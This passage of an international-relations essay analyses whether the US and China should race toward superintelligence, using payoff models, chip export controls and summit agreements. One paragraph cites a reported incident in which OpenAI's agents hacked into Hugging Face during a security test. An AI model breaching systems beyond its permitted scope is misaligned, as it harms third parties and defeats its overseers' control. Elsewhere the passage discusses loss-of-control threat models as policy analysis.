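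In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the speed and openness of the AGI race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a government that knows its rival is close behind may be less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to skip safety tests.

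### Does a lead buy safety?

The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim about lead time. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level, which is also its chance of success, is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30 per cent chance of success. At this level of enmity, the second team values the leader's success half as much as its own, so the leader's 60 per cent chance is already worth 0.3 to it and it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of just 0.2.

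But the leader in this model is ahead because of a lucky draw, while Aschenbrenner's leader gets ahead by hurrying, and its rival can hurry too. If both double their speed, the lead measured in months may not grow, and both have less time to study each generation of systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers can use a system of any given capability for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it.

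The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and they doubt that the present administration does. A government that has told its voters for years that its rival must not win would find it hard to pause for nine months, particularly if it could not be sure how far ahead it was.

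### Prisoner's Dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing usually describe the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state should race whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same view by adding one argument at a time. The table shows how their payoffs for one state change with each argument. They intend the numbers to show only the order in which a state ranks the outcomes.

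| | Case for racing | Add the risks of a race | Doubt that a lead is decisive | Add the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the risks of a race to the Prisoner's Dilemma makes mutual racing worse without changing either state's best choice. Each would still rather race alone than have both hold back, so warnings about the dangers of a race won't persuade either to stop. The game changes only when racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint. Someone who sees large benefits in cooperation could still believe a decisive advantage is worth more, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

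Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it believes the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that even far from perfect inspection could be good enough.

That 11 per cent assumes that being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. But in Katzke and Futerman's account, states see being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If being left behind were worth −100 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad because it is likely to end in war or loss of control. If a mutual race were worth −90 and being left behind −100, the state would need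 to be about 56 per cent sure. So even in a trust dilemma, the trust required depends on how bad each outcome is.

The result also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and do not want to expand. Winning the race would give such a state nothing it would lack if neither side raced, so mutual restraint is the best outcome almost by definition. The assumption is fair to use against advocates of racing, who usually describe their aims as defensive. But a defensive state may still want to win if it doubts that restraint will last. An agreement protects the United States only while China keeps it, whereas a decisive advantage would remove that worry permanently. Waltz would have recognised the temptation, though he also thought that too much power frightens other states into resisting.

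Katzke and Futerman show how a state could knowingly endanger humanity for its own security. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman use this example against Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is by definition a threat to every nation. They accept this but point out that a state may have to expose itself to a more likely threat in order to remove a threat to humanity.

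With the same numbers, the United States would be safer holding back if an agreement's inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5.

### War, theft and power at home

Katzke and Futerman's main argument against racing starts from the racers' own premise that the first superintelligence would be decisive. If so, every other nuclear power should see an American project as a threat to its survival and consider stopping it. Such a power might use cyberattacks or bomb data centres with conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear ones.

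They see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then the United States would have no one to race. The United States might hide the project, but a project of that size would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but it would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

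It is less clear how likely an attack would be. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Its author also doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would be good enough to justify a war, since there is no obvious point at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower both to attack and to worry about losing control. They still think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for a crisis.

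The weaker side's expected losses matter as much as the stronger side's intentions. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the arguments for and against the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. It counts either the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status as disempowerment. A Chinese leader who expected the Party to fall might take risks that would make no sense to one who expected slower growth and less influence.

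A similar argument applies to loss of control. For a lead to be decisive, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The usual explanation for such a jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems that improve it further. But such fast improvement would leave researchers little time to notice that their methods of control had stopped working. So a lead would matter most in the scenario where the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI. This seems to be Katzke and Futerman's strongest point, because it doesn't depend on predicting what China would do.

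They also warn that a decisive advantage over foreign states would be a decisive advantage over Americans. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the system could become too powerful for courts and elections to restrain. This is a serious objection to racing to protect democracy, but a weaker reason for a government to hold back, since its leaders might expect to be the ones in control.

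Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such AI would not necessarily be superintelligent or succeed. As evidence that existing systems knowingly break rules, they cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The incident shows that developers can already fail to contain their systems, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence because people were able to find out what had happened and intervene.

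### Would a lead be decisive?

Bargaining theorist James Fearon argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or shoot down nearly all of those that survived. It could not test either plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with a much stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

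In terms of Powell's model, Fearon thinks AI would not let a state use force against a nuclear power with only small losses, however large the gap in wealth between them. If he is right, the strongest reasons for racing and for attacking a rival's data centres disappear. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread propaganda that divides societies. Both governments would have reason to keep small groups from making such weapons, whoever was ahead.

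There are two replies to Fearon. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues add that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas at guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that disarming a nuclear power is likely. Anyone who uses it to justify racing should also admit that humans might be unable to control a superintelligence.

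The other reply is that beliefs matter even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology. A president who wrongly thought China was about to neutralise American missiles might order a strike, and a wrong belief could also start a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, being first is worth little without a wide lead.

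Rivals tend to narrow a leader's advantage in several ways. They can copy part of a model's ability by training their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation. They can also steal the model itself. AI companies generally stand at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale whose top level can resist the best-equipped states, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Rivals can also sabotage the leader. An intelligence explosion might turn a short lead into an enormous one before rivals could do any of this, but the leader would have to keep control of its systems throughout.

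Short leads weaken Aschenbrenner's case. They make it less likely that the winner could dominate other countries, and they leave the leader less time to spend on safety. They also reduce the fear behind his case, since a country that falls behind can expect to catch up.

### How the beliefs combine

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on whether a lead would be decisive. States A and B can each race or hold back. If one races alone, it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. If both race, they cut corners, the chance rises to 20 per cent, and each is equally likely to win. If B wins without a catastrophe, there is some chance that its lead is decisive, in which case B dominates A. State A regards domination and catastrophe as equally bad, and faces neither risk if both hold back.

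| Chance that B's lead would be decisive | A's risk of ruin if both race | A's risk of ruin if only B races | How sure A must be that B will hold back before doing the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52% | 81% | 85% |
| 40% | 36% | 43% | 58% |
| 20% | 28% | 24% | A should hold back whatever B does |

In the top row, A should race unless it is very confident in B. In the bottom row, A is safer letting B race alone, because joining in would raise the risk of catastrophe more than it would lower the risk of domination. If B races, racing becomes the safer choice for A once the chance that a lead is decisive reaches about 27 per cent. That threshold would be about 54 per cent if a mutual race carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 20.

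Two people can therefore agree about the dangers of AI but disagree about racing, because only one of them accepts Fearon's argument or because they disagree about what the rival would do with its power. A government that thought domination by B would be only half as bad as a global catastrophe should halve the figure in the first column, which moves it from the top row to the middle one. How bad domination would be depends on values and on the rival's intentions, so better evidence on AI would not resolve that disagreement.

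The calculation so far treats B's choice as fixed, but A can influence it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent certain to race whatever happens, because they think no real opponent is like that. They worry that a state that races because it expects a race may cause one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

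Suppose a decisive lead is 80 per cent likely, as in the top row, and A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will race. If A's choice had no effect on B, A would face a 24 per cent risk of ruin by holding back and a 19 per cent risk by racing, so it should race. But if A's racing made B 80 per cent likely to race, A's risk from racing would rise to 43 per cent. A government that ignored B's reaction would conclude that racing was safer, and would then take B's racing as proof that it had been right.

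## How far have relative gains shaped US and Chinese policy on AI?

The best evidence of which beliefs a government acts on comes from decisions that require it to sacrifice something. US export rules restrict sales to China of the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and it loses money when Washington forbids a sale to a Chinese customer. The rules are therefore a rough record of how much the United States will give up to keep China behind.

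Other motives could explain parts of the same record. A government may sell chips for the revenue, or withhold them to get something else in return. In safety talks, a government that doubts AI could cause a catastrophe will refuse limits whoever its rival is.

### From a few generations ahead to as far ahead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a technology summit on 16 September 2022 (Boston Global Forum, 2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced logic and memory chips.

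Suppose the United States is two chip generations ahead of China, and a sale would let both countries advance by one. The old policy would allow the sale because the lead stays at two. Sullivan's policy would forbid it if blocking the sale would hold China back and widen the lead to three. The old policy let American companies earn what they could as long as the United States kept a minimum lead, while Sullivan's counted any Chinese gain in these chips against a sale.

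On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised those rules, gives national security as their purpose. Nvidia had responded to the first version by designing slower chips that fell just under the limits. The 2023 revision restricted those chips too, so Nvidia designed a weaker one for China, the H20.

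When the US restricted chip exports to China, officials said they feared that China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The military fear is the one that Waltz described, while concern about surveillance is a human-rights motive that has little to do with relative gains. Revenue can't explain the controls, since American companies lost some of their best customers because of them. Bargaining doesn't fit well either, since Washington did not offer to lift the controls in exchange for anything.

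The concern was also limited to gains that Washington thought a rival could convert into military power, as with the fighter aircraft and satellites in the dispute with Japan. Trade in goods between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the year the controls began. If Washington had objected to every Chinese gain, it would have restricted much more.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended US export controls on AI chips to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle tier could import computing power equal to about 50,000 high-end chips, or twice that if its government made certain commitments. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, which would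 have limited friendly countries' gains partly because China might obtain chips through them.

### Selling the older chips

The Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, and that the government would take 25 per cent.

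Revenue is an obvious explanation for a policy that gives the government a share of each sale, and bargaining is another. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. After Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by listed firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. By then Washington was treating some controls as negotiable, which is hard to reconcile with trying to keep the largest possible lead.

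The formal rule on the H200 nevertheless limited China's share of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for licence applications with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Independent laboratories in the United States must test samples of the chips. An exporter's total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

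A government that cared only about revenue would have had no reason to add that limit. However, the limit applies to each product separately. If American customers had bought 1 million units of an older chip and then moved on to newer ones, the exporter could still send 500,000 of the older chip to China. The limit therefore protects American supply better than it protects the American lead. The bureau's stated aim was also more modest than Sullivan's. It wanted to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

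The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that Trump called the H200 "semi-obsolete" in a Fox News interview in November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The interviewer asked about Blackwell, a stronger line of Nvidia chips that the administration had refused to let the company sell to China. Trump said he would allow the sales in two or three years, when Nvidia would have something better. On 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026), he said that better chips were coming fairly soon and that China should not get the technology.

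This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. Grieco's formula shows how a government's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, *k*, might lead it to sell one chip and refuse another. The numbers below are invented.

| Sale | US gain | China's gain | The US sells if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s today | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Blackwells today | 3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Blackwells once Nvidia has something better | 2 | 3 | 2 |

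A government with a *k* of 0.5 would sell the H200 now and the Blackwell later, as Trump has described. One that cared only about revenue would sell both now, and one with a *k* of 1.5 would sell neither now. So revenue may explain why Washington sells any chips, but not why it would sell the H200 before the Blackwell. Fear of voters or Congress might explain that, because even a president who isn't worried about Chinese progress has to answer senators who are.

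Congress has generally wanted stricter limits than the president. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to stop sales of Blackwell chips to China. They have brought it into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. Another bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Both sides of the American debate over chip sales to China appeal to relative position. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The usual argument is that refusing a sale strengthens China, because Chinese developers who build on American chips are slower to build a competing industry. If relative-gains theory can justify both selling and refusing, it is hard to refute, so it has to be tested against what officials expect a particular sale to do.

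### China turns the chips down

Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the chip to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the halt on a shortage of Chinese orders. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying that China was trying to build its own range of chips and was probably many years behind.

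Grieco's formula does not predict this refusal. In the table, China gains 4 from the H200 and the United States gains 2, and a state that gains more than its partner should accept at any *k*. The refusal makes sense if Beijing counts a harm that the table omits. Every H200 a Chinese company buys is an order a Chinese chipmaker loses, and Washington could cut off the supply at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. If that harm were 5, China's gain of 4 would become a net loss of 1, and it would refuse even if it did not care how much the United States gained.

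A government may refuse a rival's chips because it worries about depending on that rival, but it would also refuse them if its own chipmakers had lobbied well. The two motives are hard to separate because a state that fears dependence will also want to protect those chipmakers.

### The rule on data centres in other countries

Chinese companies that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them from data centres in Southeast Asia, which have increasingly let Chinese customers use their machines over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

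On 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit remote access to US AI chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By comparison, Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama model in 2024. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials think people there are more likely to divert them to restricted buyers. The rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

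*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that the rule's stated aim is to prevent companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced models. The exemptions fit that aim. Chinese companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a customer. Washington allowed this use, which earns money but has little military value, and restricted the training of advanced models, which it thinks China could turn into power.

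Another exemption suggests a commercial motive. Companies based in the United States do not need the new licences for the five countries if they meet reporting conditions, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The exemption may also be the easiest way to avoid diversion, since the US government can supervise American companies more closely.

Domestic politics best explains the timing. Huang had just resigned after reports of a relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and China's foreign ministry has called the related spying allegations groundless. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not done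 so. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule.

The same episode makes it hard to say how much "the United States" cares about China's gains, because its officials wanted different things. Bessent's department wanted stricter enforcement than Lutnick's, while the president wanted his upcoming visit to China to go well. Asked that week about his advisers' disagreement, Trump said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and warned of countermeasures.

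### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese government, in its account of the meeting, complained of American "restrictions and suppression" in the field. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

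In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on this even though China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan. But neither government is known to have planned to let a machine order a nuclear strike. The statement gave neither side an advantage and did not require either to admit inspectors.

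| Meeting | What the governments agreed | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views on the risks of AI | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | An option neither is known to have wanted |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Some secrecy, if they use the channel |
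| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | Possibly speed in combat |

The Trump administration calls AI "superintelligence" (SI), whether or not a system exceeds human ability. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced an SI Dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for SI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each government would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

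The missing details matter because reporting an accident reveals something about the system that caused it. If an American company lost control of a model that could break into secure networks, a useful warning to Beijing would also reveal that such a model existed and roughly what it could do. The side with stronger systems would give away more. A government worried about relative gains would therefore want a channel it could choose not to use, and this one seems to allow that.

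In a speech on 10 November setting out the American position, Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing and "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, but that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods for testing whether a model obeys its operators would make both countries safer and give neither much military power, but sharing methods for testing whether it can design a weapon would reveal more that is militarily useful.

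Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement, because armed forces have a reason to want the speed they would be giving up. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. An army that waited for human approval could lose to one that did not. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

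China's account of the meeting was more cautious. Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. Even the incident channel may be less settled than Washington suggested. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a partly automated compilation of Singaporean news reports, says the two sides agreed in principle to explore one. It also reports that the Chinese account did not mention chips.

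Relative-gains theory explains fairly well why the two governments have agreed where compliance requires little sacrifice and left vague whatever might expose one of them. But a government that doubted the danger from AI would behave the same way, since symbolic agreements require no sacrifice and make a summit look successful. James Chen, an analyst at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thought Trump badly needed a success after his party's midterm losses.

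Bargaining may also have limited the agenda. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy and build trust. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so each side has reason to keep its hardest demands for later.

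The next occasion is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that American officials had cut down the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) later reported Trump saying that Xi would come. But on 4 December, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), Trump said only that he expected China to be represented, without specifying by whom. The Realitatea article lists new technologies among the summit's main subjects, but also simpler regulation.

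### Why neither government wants to slow down

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. At other times he has said he fears ending up in a "deep second position".

These remarks give different reasons for the same policy. The fear of second place is a concern about relative gains. Calling the technology almost completely good implies that there is little danger to remove, which means a small *d* in the acceptance condition, where *d* is the amount by which an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe. Someone who believed that would refuse to slow down even if China did not exist. Trump's willingness to set up an incident channel shows that he sees some danger, but it does little to show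 that he sees enough to give anything up to reduce it.

Some American politicians judge the danger very differently from the president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She and the president both face China as a rival, so the rivalry can't explain their disagreement, which most likely comes from different views of how dangerous the technology is.

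China has asked for more coordination than the United States has. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. But Beijing has rejected calls for a slowdown. A country that is behind has good reason to want rules but no pause, because international rules might give it a say over the leader's systems, while a pause would keep it behind for as long as the pause lasted.

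An American official could object to a pause for the opposite reason. If it stopped only the most advanced projects, Chinese companies could keep working until they caught up. Each government can therefore argue that a pause would favor the other, depending on the kind of pause. Baruch and Gromyko made similar arguments in 1946 about whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

Chinese officials also distrust American motives. In March 2023, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were damaging joint efforts to manage AI's risks.

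Sullivan gave those officials some grounds for this view when he named the size of the lead as the goal in his speech. If Beijing believes that Washington wants the largest lead it can get, it will suspect that American warnings about dangerous AI serve the same goal. Chinese officials may then discount the danger because Americans are describing it. But a government that wanted better terms or an end to the export controls would also complain loudly about containment. Beijing raised the controls at the Geneva talks, which were supposed to be about risk.

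### Is China racing?

Trump's policy assumes that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could bring one about.

Chinese policy gives his argument some support. The government's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 mainly aims to get factories, hospitals and public services to use AI, and targets more than 70 per cent adoption of certain AI tools by 2027. China's restrictions on H200 imports are better evidence because they limit its own access to some of the best chips it could legally buy. A government that thought the first superintelligence would decide its fate within a few years would be unlikely to do that.

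China's government published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said its goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke of developing superintelligence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar them from buying. If he is right, turning down Nvidia's H200 chips is easier for Beijing than it appears, because its best companies already have stronger ones. Beijing might also be preparing for a long race, in which its own chip industry would matter more than one year's imports.

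Whether the evidence shows that China is racing the United States depends on what "race" means. Chinese companies are plainly trying to catch up with American ones, and the state wants China to lead. There is much less evidence of the crash programme that American advocates of racing describe, in which a government devotes everything it can to reaching superintelligence first. A US official could accept this and still worry, because China's policy could change faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

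Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the story of a US-China AI race is popular because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple message. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", made in a submission that also asked for relief from state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that the US would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

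Abiri also doubts that the lead is worth protecting if doing so reduces safety. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But those figures compare chatbots, and the countries could still differ widely in their ability to carry out cyberattacks or in the number of chips they can use. His account of who benefits, rather than relative gains, could explain domestic deregulation, which costs the companies nothing. It doesn't explain the export controls, which the leading chip company fought for years.

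### What the public would accept

In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had hosted Sullivan's speech, about four in five Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A similar share thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

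Many people must have given both answers. The answers are consistent if those people expect the United States to lead anyway, or see the slower pace as a small sacrifice. Gallup did not tell respondents that China would continue at full speed when it asked about slowing down, and support might well have been lower if it had. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, support for a trade proposal fell when China stood to gain more. Military fears about AI are stronger than fears about imports, so support for slowing down AI could fall by more.

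Chinese and American opinion seems to differ most on how dangerous AI is. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese respondents were richer and more urban than the population as a whole, and people who like useful products may still fear a superintelligence. But if Chinese leaders share that confidence, they would see an agreement to slow down as giving up a lot to guard against a small risk, even with a partner they trusted.

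## What kinds of agreement can rivals accept despite the concern?

Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI would require little sacrifice from either side. A more demanding agreement has to address the rival's gain. It can do so by shrinking the gap between the two sides' gains, making the rival's gain harder to turn into power, or lowering *k*, the weight a government puts on the gap. Governments have tried five designs that work in one or more of these ways.

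### Equal ceilings

An equal ceiling allows each side the same amount of something, such as long-range warheads, but the two sides usually have to give up different amounts to reach it. If A has 100 missiles and B has 60, an equal ceiling of 60 or fewer requires A to give up 40 more than B.

| Limit | A's missiles | B's missiles | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | Stay at 100 | Can rise by 40 | 0 once B builds up |
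| 60 each | Fall by 40 | Stay at 60 | 0 |
| 30 each | Fall by 70 | Fall by 30 | 0 |
| Freeze at present numbers | Stay at 100 | Stay at 60 | 40 |

Any equal ceiling erases A's lead of 40, so B gains relative to A. A has little reason to accept one unless the lead was useless or B was about to catch up anyway. A freeze protects A's lead but requires B to accept being behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 openly set unequal limits, allowing Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan signed, came to resent its share, and in 1934 announced that it would leave.

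Equal limits are easiest to set on something nobody has yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed when Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described it. Under such a ban, neither the United States nor China would have to dismantle anything. But if American companies are closer to building a superintelligence, the ban would still favour China, because the United States would give up its better chance of being first.

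### More members

A pact between only two rivals lets other states catch up. If A and B both stop at 100 units while C grows from 70 to 90, their lead over C shrinks from 30 units to 10. If C also stops, they keep their lead, but C needs a reason to join. China and India needed one before they accepted limits on CFCs.

Snidal's model gives another reason to add states to an agreement, since a state with many partners worries less about each one's gain. That works only if the new members are not serious rivals. Adding Brazil to a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia would not change how many warheads either wants, but adding China would.

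Many countries will more readily join an agreement that requires little of them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024. The report could make governments take the danger more seriously, which would help later agreements, but it placed no limits on them.

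### Side payments

A payment narrows a gap by twice its own size, because the payer loses what the other side gains.

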